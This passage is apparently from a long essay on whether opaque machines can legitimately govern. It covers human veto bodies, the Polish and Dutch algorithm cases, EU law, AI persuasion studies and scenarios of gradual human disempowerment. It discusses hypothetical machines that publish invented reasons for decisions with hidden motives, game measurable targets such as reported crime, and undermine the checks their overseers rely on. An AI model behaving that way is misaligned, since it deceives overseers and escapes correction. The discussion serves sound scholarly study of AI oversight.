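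If the constable had a badge, he would have authority without having to explain why he chose that piece of litter. So the example supports a requirement that the public know who rules, which a machine could easily meet if a parliament installed it by a televised vote. The secret state supports a stronger requirement, that the public know how the ruler rules. How much explanation this takes depends on the limit the ruler has to observe. Anyone with a thermometer can check whether the machine obeys a law against setting any home below 16 degrees. But to check whether it obeys a law against using fuel to punish its critics, people have to know why it cut off a home's supply, not just that the home is cold.

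Lazar thinks that those in power owe explanations primarily to the political community as a whole. He contrasts this with Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), which defends an individual's right to explanation, though he regards the two views as complementary. Suppose the machine cuts a household's fuel for a good reason but without following its procedures. The household may have little to complain about, but everyone can object that the machine exceeded its limits. If the machine has wrongly listed the house as empty, a general report to parliament will not help the people living there, who need an explanation of their own case. Lazar asks that the powerful be able to give an explanation that a reasonably competent citizen can use, not that they explain every decision.

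Even a published reason may be one that the people affected cannot answer. Suppose a machine that has learned from past data cuts a household's fuel because the house resembles others whose owners wasted fuel. The household cannot answer a claim about other people's houses the way it could answer a claim that it had left its own windows open. This matters if, as the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues, people must be able to *see* that institutions treat them as equals. He thinks people disagree too much about justice, and judge each other's interests too unreliably, to take equal treatment on trust.

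Under a more permissive form of publicity, some opaque tools would be acceptable, provided that citizens could read the reasons for introducing them and appeal to people who give reasons. This seems reasonable for a program that schedules hospital appointments. It does less to justify a ruling machine, because no institution that gives reasons would remain above the machine to decide whether to keep it.

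### Whether machines face a double standard

A judge who refuses bail cannot list everything that influenced her. Nobody can read her brain, and some of the reasons in her ruling may have occurred to her only after she had made up her mind. People still regard her orders as binding. Some philosophers conclude that critics of opaque machines apply a double standard:

1. Human officials can have authority even though nobody can inspect how they reach their decisions.
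2. Machines need not meet a standard that human officials don't have to meet.
3. Opacity alone therefore doesn't deprive a machine of authority.

Estlund's own model supports this argument. English and American juries normally give no reasons for their verdicts, and voters in a secret ballot give none for their votes. Yet both juries and voters can bind people who are sure the decision was wrong.

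Defenders of publicity can point out that a jury's unexplained verdict comes at the end of a very open procedure. The public hears the evidence and knows what question the jury had to answer. People also know roughly what jurors want, because jurors are people, whereas a machine's objective may be unlike any human aim. A machine might still be able to take a jury's place, but only if the procedure around it replaced what people already know about each other.

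Scale also matters. Lazar notes that the head of the company behind COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, can influence bail decisions in dozens of American jurisdictions by giving its engineers a single instruction. Suppose that 1,000 courts each have their own judge, and each judge has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden prejudice against tenants. About 50 courts will be prejudiced, and lawyers can find them by comparing them with the other 950. If one machine with the same 5 per cent chance of prejudice decides in every court, the expected number is still 50, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. If it is 1,000, lawyers have no unprejudiced court to use for comparison.

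Danaher grants that people already rely on experts they cannot follow. He regards this as a compromise that they should improve on if they can, and he expects the gap between ordinary citizens and those who control the data to widen. This is a fair reply, but he thereby concedes that human government also falls short of the ideal, so anyone who holds machines to that ideal must hold ministers to it too.

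The complaint about double standards is most convincing for steps that nobody ever explained. A border officer who compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph can't say how she recognises faces, and nobody asks her to, so travellers lose no explanation if a machine takes over. Asylum applicants do lose one if a machine takes over refusals for which officials used to give reasons. Machines also have an advantage, because inspectors can experiment on a copy of a machine but not on a copy of a judge. People can therefore hold human and machine rulers to the same standard, that it must be possible to find out whether they keep within their limits, and still ask for different evidence about each.

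### Two rulers that decide identically

Suppose two machines, A and B, have issued identical fuel orders for ten years. This winter, both cut the heating allowance in a northern district and publish the same reason, that the pipeline to the district is full. A made the cut because the pipeline is full. B cuts the allowance of districts where few people vote, and a separate program then generates a respectable reason. Their orders have matched because the districts with full pipelines have so far always been those with low turnout.

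| Pipeline | Turnout | What A does | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Low | Cuts the allowance | Cuts the allowance |
| Full | High | Cuts the allowance | Leaves it alone |
| Has room | Low | Leaves it alone | Cuts the allowance |
| Has room | High | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |

The ten-year record contains only the cases in the top and bottom rows, so past results alone give no reason to prefer A. Both machines satisfy Raz's normal justification condition, because households do equally well by obeying either. But B's orders don't rest on reasons that apply to the households, so B fails his dependence condition, at least if that condition is about what actually produced the order.

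Danaher would object that B's subjects are scrutinising a factor that does not affect the decision. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises a later version of Lazar's view, according to which a computer system that governs must show that it can make the right decisions for the right reasons. B's decision has so far been right, but B makes it for a bad reason. On Estlund's theory, an honest justification for obeying B would have to mention that its published reasons are invented, and many qualified people would reject that justification.

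The difference affects people when they appeal. Suppose residents prove that an engineer misread a gauge and that the pipeline has room. A restores the allowance, while B keeps the cut and its program generates another reason. An explanation helps someone challenge a decision only if disproving the stated reason could change the result.

So A and B never decided identically in every *possible* case. Suppose B's builders alter it until it would do exactly what A would do in every row of the table and in any other circumstances. B would then restore the allowance whenever the pipeline had room, whatever the turnout. It would be hard to still call the published reason invented, because the pipeline would determine what B did. B's inner steps might still differ from A's, as two pupils can get the same answer to a sum by different methods, and any account of those steps might still be false. A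 false account would be a fault in B, but a much smaller one than hiding a purpose.

The most important question about a ruler's stated reasons is whether its decisions would change if those reasons stopped being true. Inspectors cannot tell this from ten years of identical orders. As in Lem's medicine case, they could find out by altering the data in a copy of each machine, but only if somebody suspected that turnout mattered.

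### Obeying without a duty to obey

Pure instrumentalists hold that results alone make a procedure legitimate, so an opaque machine should rule if it governs better than people do. Danaher objects that this view would permit officials to treat witnesses cruelly whenever that produced more accurate verdicts. He recognises, however, that an instrumentalist can count the witnesses' suffering among the results. Instrumentalists can also count people's dislike of a ruler they don't understand, and still favour the machine if it prevents a famine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* concludes that handing certain kinds of decision to AI would harm political legitimacy, but it assumes that legitimacy requires at least a minimum of democracy, which pure instrumentalists deny.

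Lazar also leaves some room for such a machine. He accepts that a good enough end can make undemocratic power permissible, though the objections to it remain. The power stops being permissible once a less objectionable method could achieve something comparable. Suppose a crop disease threatens a million people, and only an opaque machine can organise the distribution of food in time. A government might be right to use it, but only until the harvests recovered or engineers had a readable program that did the job nearly as well.

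On Lazar's view, the machine would still lack authority during the famine if nobody could tell whether it was governing properly. The famine would give people strong reasons to do most of what the machine ordered, because others might starve if they didn't. But if it told a driver to take an empty lorry to a village, and she could see no point in the trip, the order alone would not oblige her to go. A ruler with authority could require the trip even if the driver disagreed. A machine that coordinates millions of people would often have to give orders whose point they could not see, and it would most need authority for those orders.

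## Whether a human veto can work

A government that let an opaque machine distribute food during a famine would probably appoint people who could stop it. In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem gave his economic regulator a veto body of this kind but saw three difficulties with it. The body would usually not know whether to act, it would disable the regulation if it acted too often, and it was unclear whose interests it would represent.

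Simple arithmetic shows roughly how serious the first two problems are. All three have since appeared in real systems where officials could overrule a program that scored unemployed people or selected people for fraud investigations.

### Six good stops out of fifty-six

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, and 10 of them are harmful. Its reviewers catch 60 per cent of the harmful decisions and wrongly stop 5 per cent of the rest. They stop about 56 decisions, 6 of them harmful, and miss the other 4 harmful ones. Only about one stop in nine is correct, because there are 99 harmless decisions for every harmful one and even a low error rate produces many mistaken stops.

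The same reviewers could be more or less ready to stop the machine. With invented figures, their choice might look like this:

| Readiness to stop | Harmful decisions stopped | Harmless decisions stopped | Harmful decisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (30% of harmful, 1% of harmless) | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Medium (60% and 5%) | 6 | 50 | 4 |
| High (90% and 25%) | 9 | 248 | 1 |

The best row depends on the stakes. At medium readiness, the veto is worth having only if a harmful decision does more than about eight times as much damage as a mistaken stop. Moving from medium to high readiness prevents 3 more harmful decisions but adds 198 mistaken stops, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful decision is more than 66 times as bad as a mistaken stop. Reviewers could therefore stop the machine more readily when lives are at stake than when it is setting parking charges. But they would have to recognise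 when the stakes were high, which would have been difficult in Lem's medicine case because the machine was promoting something for people's teeth.

A better machine also makes the reviewers' record look worse. If only 1 decision in 1,000 is harmful, then in 10,000 decisions the medium reviewers stop 6 of the 10 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones. Nearly 99 in 100 of their stops are mistakes, so a government might question whether to keep the reviewers, even though they still prevent more than half of the harm.

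The second difficulty is more serious than these figures suggest, because a regulator's decisions depend on one another. Suppose a plan for distributing food consists of 20 decisions about lorries, fuel, warehouses and prices, and fails if the reviewers stop any of them. If all 20 are harmless and the reviewers judge each one separately, the chance that the plan survives is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The chance is 82 per cent at low readiness and about 0.3 per cent at high readiness. The reviewers could avoid this by judging the plan as a whole, but a whole plan is harder to understand than any of its parts.

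Stopping the machine is not a safe default either, because a veto body's caution can cause people to starve. Lem writes later in the same chapter that every action starts from incomplete knowledge, so a living thing must either take risks or refrain from acting, and it would die if it always refrained.

Lem also expected a machine to look for another route after each veto. If reviewers have a 60 per cent chance of catching each harmful route, they will stop five in a row only about 8 per cent of the time.

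These results all depend on how well the reviewers judge. If they caught 95 per cent of the harmful decisions and wrongly stopped 0.5 per cent of the rest, about two-thirds of their vetoes would be correct, and they would prevent nearly all of the harm. Whether people can come close to that accuracy is an empirical question.

### Poland's unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the program scored every entry from 0 to 8. The final calculation determined the person's profile, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for.

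The interview questions sounded open, but each answer had to come from a fixed list. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 prepared answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. Applicants didn't know the nature of the mechanism. The first profile covered 2 per cent of the unemployed, the second 65 per cent and the third 33 per cent. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be put in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help.

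Clerks could change the profile the program chose but did so in fewer than 1 case in 100, which limits how many mistakes their review could have corrected. If the program had put 10 per cent of people in the wrong profile, the clerks would have corrected fewer than a tenth of the mistakes, even if every change they made was right.

The low rate of changes is unlikely to mean that clerks generally trusted the program's profiles. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Individual clerks may have thought differently from their job centres.

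The government's reasons for introducing the program suggest a better explanation. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that policy-makers presented the scores as "objective" and the clerks' assessments as "subjective". They had criticised the old system as hard to follow and open to arbitrary decisions. A clerk who changed a profile was therefore bringing back the personal judgement that the program was supposed to remove. Any government that installs a machine because it distrusts its officials, and then relies on the same officials to correct the machine, will have this problem.

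Outside review ended the scheme, rather than the clerks' power to change results. Many unemployed people complained under administrative law, and the Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court. The main objection was that parliament should have decided by statute which data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The court agreed in 2018, and the government scrapped the system the following year. The ruling had little to do with whether the profiles were accurate.

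### A secret system and a secret check

The Dutch government's SyRI system linked files from tax offices, benefit agencies and municipalities to find people who might be committing fraud. It could use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and education. Officials had called an earlier file-linking arrangement, which ended in 2010, "the black box".

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI worked. A program replaced names with codes and gave points for each sign of risk, with more for rarer signs. When a case passed a threshold, analysts at a government inspectorate received the person's real details, looked for false alarms and chose whom to report. A risk report did not establish fraud, but several agencies could use it, and the ministry could keep it for two years without telling the person.

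The State would not disclose SyRI's risk indicators or model, even to the judges, because people might then adjust their behaviour. It told the court that SyRI was only a simple decision tree, but the judges said they could not check this.

The judges accepted much of the State's case. They agreed that fraud was costly and that the government should use new technology against it, and they assumed that SyRI did not yet use self-learning methods. But they held that the law violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because outsiders could not see or verify enough. People named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and others could not find out whether the State had used their data properly. Nobody could tell whether the program was treating poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. That risk was real, since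 the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect.

The court rejected the system despite the analysts' check. It found that the check did not make up for the program's secrecy, because the public didn't know how the analysts made their final selection and the people affected heard nothing about it.

The judgment also gives a modern example of Lem's third difficulty. A steering group advised the minister on each project, but he did not have to follow its advice, and its members came from bodies with their own interest in fighting fraud. The inspectorate had a seat on the group, could take part in a project itself, and made the final selection. Nobody in the arrangement represented the people whose files the program read.

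The court objected that the law provided neither insight into SyRI's model nor other safeguards to compensate, and that no independent third party reviewed a project's use of data beforehand. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, or require the State to publish everything. A government might therefore be able to keep the signs of risk from the public if it showed them to an inspector independent of the agencies involved.

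### How well people check algorithms

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made entirely by computer, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the 7 defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information themselves.

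Green concludes that most research gives little reason to expect a human veto to help. People often defer to automated advice, even after training and explicit instructions to check it. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged matches correct three times as often as they were. When people do overrule algorithms, they frequently make the decisions worse. Judges in several parts of the United States overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

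Explanations don't reliably help either. In some experiments they made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, including wrong ones, and one study found that people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its errors. This complicates Rudin's case for interpretable models. An official with a few minutes for each case may miss faults in a readable model that engineers with time to study it might well find.

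Green's second complaint is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may only accompany sentences that judges would have passed anyway.

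The reviewer can also take the blame for other people's choices. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, their chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the companies behind the system blamed its operators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use the system are more responsible than the detective, who had no say in that decision.

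A large experiment by the European Commission's research centre supports Green's first complaint. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and asked them to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some participants were given a system that discriminated and others one designed to be fair. Participants followed the discriminatory system's recommendations as often as the fair one's, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. When participants had no AI advice, their choices were less gender-biased, although their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which is Lem's third difficulty. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the centre's own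 account, argues for more than human checks.

These results may not hold in real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies in which people verify outputs in artificial tasks. Participants may be less careful than a bank employee who will have to answer for a bad loan, or more careful because they know somebody is watching how they decide and they have no other cases waiting. Poland's clerks, however, worked in real job centres and hardly ever intervened.

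### What European law requires

European law gives people a version of the right to explanation that some philosophers defend. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. Green considers this restriction easy to evade, because an agency can add an official who approves whatever the program recommends. But British and European regulators have said that such rubber-stamping doesn't count as human involvement.

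In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what an explanation of an automated decision has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit standing too low. The court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles the assessment actually applied, in a form that let her understand which of her data it had used and how. Giving her the algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

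Such information would help her judge whether the stated reasons had actually caused the refusal. The court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. This is roughly the kind of independent inspection that SyRI lacked.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers to build systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that the Act also requires overseers to have the necessary skills, training and authority, though people disagree about what this involves. Telling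 overseers that they tend to rely on the system too much will probably not stop them from doing so, given the evidence that excessive trust persists after training.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's older restriction on solely automated decisions, it also applies when an official makes the decision based on the system's output, so the right remains even if the official merely approves that output.

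Neither article has much effect yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Article 86 is outside the chapter with these duties, and its original start date was 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems in the listed areas, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

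These rights also belong only to people who can point to a decision about themselves. The phone customer could ask why a company had refused her. If a ruling machine changed housing rules to delay marriages, it would affect millions of people without deciding any of their cases. They could not learn the purpose of the new rules through a right to an explanation of their own case.

### When review works

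*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework for human oversight in which reviewers should step in when the system is wrong and trust it when it is right, well enough that people and system together do better than either alone. This is a demanding standard, but Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a field experiment that seems to have met it.

The experiment took place in an American county's child protection service. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided which families to investigate. They had only minutes for each family and investigated about 30 per cent. In a trial covering 4,681 cases, the teams could consult an algorithm for a randomly chosen set of families. It scored the risk that a child would go into foster care within two years from 1 to 20. The workers didn't have to look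 at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where they could.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams could see the score than in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall. They did not investigate more of the children with high scores, so they were not simply following the algorithm. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some searching through a family's history and led them to focus on recent changes. Grimon and Mills also found smaller gaps in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged children, but these reductions were not statistically significant.

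The trial is strong evidence that an algorithm can help people who make the decisions, but weaker evidence for a veto, where the machine decides and people intervene. To test a veto, the county would have had to let the algorithm decide some cases alone, which was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done by itself and concluded that the workers with the score probably did better. Green, despite his pessimism, cites a similar case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

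Several features of the Colorado trial may explain why its workers did better than Poland's clerks. The Colorado workers knew what went into the score, because it used records they could already read. They also had information the algorithm didn't, such as what the caller had just reported, whereas a Polish clerk had to fit a person's situation into prepared answers. And the Colorado workers discussed each case as a team.

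To extend the veto calculation to a team, suppose two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of harmful decisions and wrongly stop 5 per cent of the others, and they make their mistakes independently. If either can stop the machine, they catch 84 per cent of the harmful decisions but stop about 97 harmless ones in 1,000. If both must agree, they stop only 2 or 3 harmless decisions but catch just 36 per cent of the harmful ones. Two reviewers who talk to each other can improve on both rules if each knows something the other doesn't. If they have the same training and read the same summary, they will tend to miss the same things, so the second reviewer adds little.

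Green would put the most important check earlier. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suited the decision and show evidence that the human reviewers could do what the agency expected of them. The agency would then need approval after a public review. This would help with Lem's first difficulty, because people could take months over one decision about the system instead of minutes over each of its outputs. It would also help with the third, since the public would have a say. It works less well for a machine that keeps learning, because the machine may behave differently a few years after approval, and people would have to repeat the review.

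Child protection also has a check on its results that most government policy lacks. Hospital records showed which children had come to harm, independently of the workers and the algorithm, so researchers could find out whether the arrangement was working. In Lem's medicine case, the scientists would eventually have learned from the birth figures that their animal tests had missed something, but by then the mutations would already have spread.

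## Whether advice and single tasks stay short of rule

The social workers in Colorado used their algorithm in a way Lem would have accepted, since it advised them and they made the decisions. Lem rejected rule by machines, but he wanted them to model society and was willing to give them single tasks. A society that kept to these uses might still end up under machine rule. People who cannot check the advice might come to be bound by it, and many single tasks might add up to a government nobody chose.

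### A machine that informed managers

Stafford Beer, whose self-regulating steel mill Lem had criticised, began work on a national economy seven years after *Summa Technologiae*. Salvador Allende's government in Chile was nationalising industry, and in July 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development corporation, wrote to Beer to ask for help managing it. Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) is a history of the resulting system, Project Cybersyn.

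Factories sent a few figures, such as output, energy use and absences, to Santiago by telex, a network of teleprinters. Beer turned the figures into ratios so that officials could compare a cement works with a textile mill. Suppose a factory makes 60 tons a day, could make 80 with its existing resources, and could make 100 if somebody removed a bottleneck. In Beer's terms, its "productivity" is 60/80 = 0.75, its "latency" is 80/100 = 0.8, and its "performance" is the product of the two, 0.6. Low productivity suggests trouble inside the factory, while low latency suggests that the factory needs investment.

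A program called Cyberstride compared each new value with earlier ones and estimated whether a change was a chance fluctuation or the start of a trend. Warnings went first to the factory's managers, and went up a level only if the managers failed to solve the problem within an agreed time. This gave the economy something like the reflexes that Philonous, in Lem's *Dialogues*, found lacking in a system that sent every decision upwards.

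People made the decisions at each level, and Cyberstride could not give orders. Beer liked to tell how he once sketched the system's levels for Allende, who said "At last, the people" when Beer reached the top level, where he had meant to put the president.

The system achieved less than Beer had planned, but it was useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and threatened the country's supplies. The government used the telex network to find out which goods were short and where, and to direct the trucks that were still running. The forecasting software had little to do with this. Beer's team also built a futuristic operations room with seven armchairs and wall screens, but nobody ever ran the economy from it. The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project.

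Cybersyn shows that people can build an advisory system for an economy and leave the decisions to managers. It is weak evidence that such a system stays advisory, because the project lasted only about two years and the managers never came to depend on it.

In *Frictions*, a collection on the history of cybernetics, Gómez-Venegas (2023) argues that the famous room also distracts from the core of the project, which he locates in the telex lines, the encoding rules, the mainframe and the forecasting programs. He argues that these reorganised the relations between the people they connected. If workers stay at home because of a cruel foreman, the ministry receives an absence figure. The minister is free to decide what to do, but she will be deciding about absence and may never hear about the foreman.

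A chapter by Sebastian Vehlken in Gómez-Venegas's collection makes a related objection to FuturICT, a European proposal, never built, to model society on a global scale. Vehlken argues that turning people's deliberation into material for a model inevitably leaves out part of society's complexity. A model might correctly forecast how citizens would vote on a pension reform tomorrow. If officials acted on the forecast instead of holding the vote, the campaign that might have changed people's minds would never happen.

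### Prediction without action

A more recent proposal is for an adviser designed to have no aims of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. One part would propose theories to explain the data and estimate the probability of each. Another would answer questions by weighing the theories against each other, so that its answers expressed its uncertainty.

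In Lem's medicine case, animal tests wrongly reassure the scientists about the tooth medicine. A Scientist AI might give a 70 per cent probability to the theory that the medicine has no effect on births, and 30 per cent to the theory that it reduces births among people who also take something else. It would report a 30 per cent chance of a fall in births, which would be a good reason to keep investigating. It also would not promote the medicine or look for another method after a veto.

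But somebody still has to ask how a policy would affect births. If ministers ask only which of 10,000 policies would raise living standards most, and then adopt the top one, they are doing the regulator's search themselves and may pick the same medicine. The machine could explain the mechanism if they asked, but they have no particular reason to ask about a policy for people's teeth.

Some predictions also change what they predict, as Dubarle had noticed. Suppose a country has enough petrol for ordinary use, but not for every driver to fill up on the same day. If the machine publicly forecasts no shortage, people buy as usual and there is none. If it forecasts a shortage, they rush to the pumps and cause one. Both forecasts would be correct, so the goal of accuracy alone doesn't favour either, although the choice matters a great deal to the drivers.

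One solution is to have the machine forecast what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. It would then gain nothing by influencing people. However, officials cannot check such a forecast once they have acted on it. If the government imports grain because the machine predicted a famine, and nobody starves, officials cannot tell whether the grain prevented a famine or was unnecessary.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use their predictor as a guardrail for AI systems that do act. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. This would be more than advice, since the guardrail would block actions without a further human decision. It would have a single task, and people would have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to allow.

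### When advice is hard to refuse

An adviser can end up ruling without anybody intending it. Suppose a minister has to make 100 decisions, each between two options. She is right 70 per cent of the time, the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 34 times, and the machine will be right in 27 of those cases. If she can't tell which 7 are the exceptions, she will do best by following the machine every time. She still signs the decisions, but a conscientious person in her position could not realistically overrule the machine.

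That minister defers for a good reason. But a persuasive enough adviser could also win her over without being right more often. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how persuasive current systems are. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

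The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had been paid to research them and stood to win up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

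The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI systems wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The restriction also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

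False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Listeners' sense that a persuader had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. This is the most worrying result for Lem's distinction because it suggests that people can feel well advised and free to disagree while having little ability to detect bad advice.

Unlike the participants, ministers have staff who can check facts and opponents who want to expose mistakes. Prior knowledge also gave some protection, since the AI's lead was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less informed ones. A government can instruct its adviser to inform rather than persuade, though it would have to find out whether the adviser complied.

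The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This may be less reassuring for a government, whose officials would consult their adviser every week and might sign something binding while they were still convinced. In another of the experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7. Months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity had already received the money from the first.

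An adviser that served the same minister for years might also learn which arguments work on her, though it is unclear how much more persuasive this would make it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes conflicting results. One study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects.

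A government could limit its adviser to short, slow replies, which removed the AI's advantage in the experiment, but it would lose much of the information it wanted the adviser for. It could also test whether officials are still deciding. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. An auditor could likewise add 20 recommendations with serious known faults to a year's advice, and cancel any accepted ones before they take effect. A minister who follows 98 per cent of genuine recommendations is still making her own decisions if she rejects 18 of the 20 faulty ones, but has left them to the machine if she rejects only 1.

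### Tasks that add up

Lem's other exception was for machines with a single task. E. M. Forster had already imagined in "The Machine Stops" (1909) where a long series of such tasks might lead. In the story, people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. People have gradually handed everything over to the Machine, without it seizing power. Those who maintain it each know only their own part, so nobody alive "understood the monster as a whole".

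When the music develops a fault, people complain to a committee, which refers them to the Mending Apparatus. They soon get used to the fault and the next one. Eventually the Mending Apparatus breaks down, and nobody knows how to repair it.

Forster blames the love of comfort, which doesn't explain why no town or company held back. In "What failure looks like" (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that institutions that refuse to use machines fall behind those that use them. Machines improve fastest at goals people can measure, so the institutions that use them get better figures. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise the satisfaction people report than to help them live well.

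Suppose a city lets a program run its police, and reported burglaries fall from 1,000 a year to 600. The program has made reporting a burglary so tedious that many victims give up, while actual burglaries have risen from 1,200 to 1,300. Neighbouring cities see the 40 per cent fall in reports and buy the program. A council could still discover the problem by surveying households. Christiano fears that machines will also become good at influencing whatever people use to check, until human reasoning can no longer keep up.

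His argument needs machines that pursue the wrong target. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a loss of control that could occur even if each machine did roughly what its owner wanted. They ask why large institutions serve people at all, and answer that voting and law are only part of the reason. Institutions also need people:

- **The economy** needs workers, and it needs customers who have wages to spend. If machines do the work, companies have less reason to produce what most people want.
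- **The state** needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A state that taxed AI companies and carried out its orders by machine would have less to fear from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue.
- **Culture** needs people to create ideas and pass them on, which tends to weed out ideas that harm the people who hold them. If machines write and select most of what people read, ideas can spread without being good for anyone.

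Losses in one area worsen losses in the others. For example, companies that earn most of a country's income can lobby for laws that suit them, and machine-written media can make those laws seem normal. Unlike Lem's story, this scenario has no central machine, so a body with veto power would have no single system to stop.

Government offices could come to depend on each other's machines in the same way. Suppose a tax office uses a program to estimate incomes. The housing office uses the estimates to allocate flats, the benefits office checks claims against the housing list, and the tax program learns from the benefits office's fraud cases. Each office has delegated only one task. But if the tax office goes back to human assessors who take a year to estimate incomes, the housing office can't allocate flats in the meantime.

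Critics doubt that the process would go far if each machine served its owner. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued when the paper came out that people could have their own AI systems warn them that they are losing influence and help them keep it, as long as the systems do what their users intend and making them do so costs little.

Defenders can reply that a warning isn't always enough. A company whose AI correctly predicts that everyone would be better off with human managers will still lose customers if it is the only one paying for them. The companies would need an agreement, as countries do when they limit fishing. Loyal AI systems might make such agreements easier to negotiate and police, or they might help each company find ways around them. The disagreement depends largely on which effect is stronger, and nobody has much evidence about that.

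Pensioners pose another difficulty for the theory. Democracies give them large sums although they no longer work, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But today's workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so pensioners have unusually wide support. Oil states also provide evidence for both sides. Many are autocracies, but Norway built strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it has kept them. If Norway is a guide, much depends on the institutions a country has before its government stops needing its people.

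### What governments have handed over

Voters have shown little interest in being governed by AI. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes a candidate in northern England who promised to let software guide him and won 99 of about 36,000 votes. A similar candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, won 327 of 11,500. Governments have been keener. In 2023 Romania presented "Ion", an AI adviser that would summarise what citizens wanted. The prime minister's live conversation with it turned out to be staged, and by early 2025 its website no longer responded.

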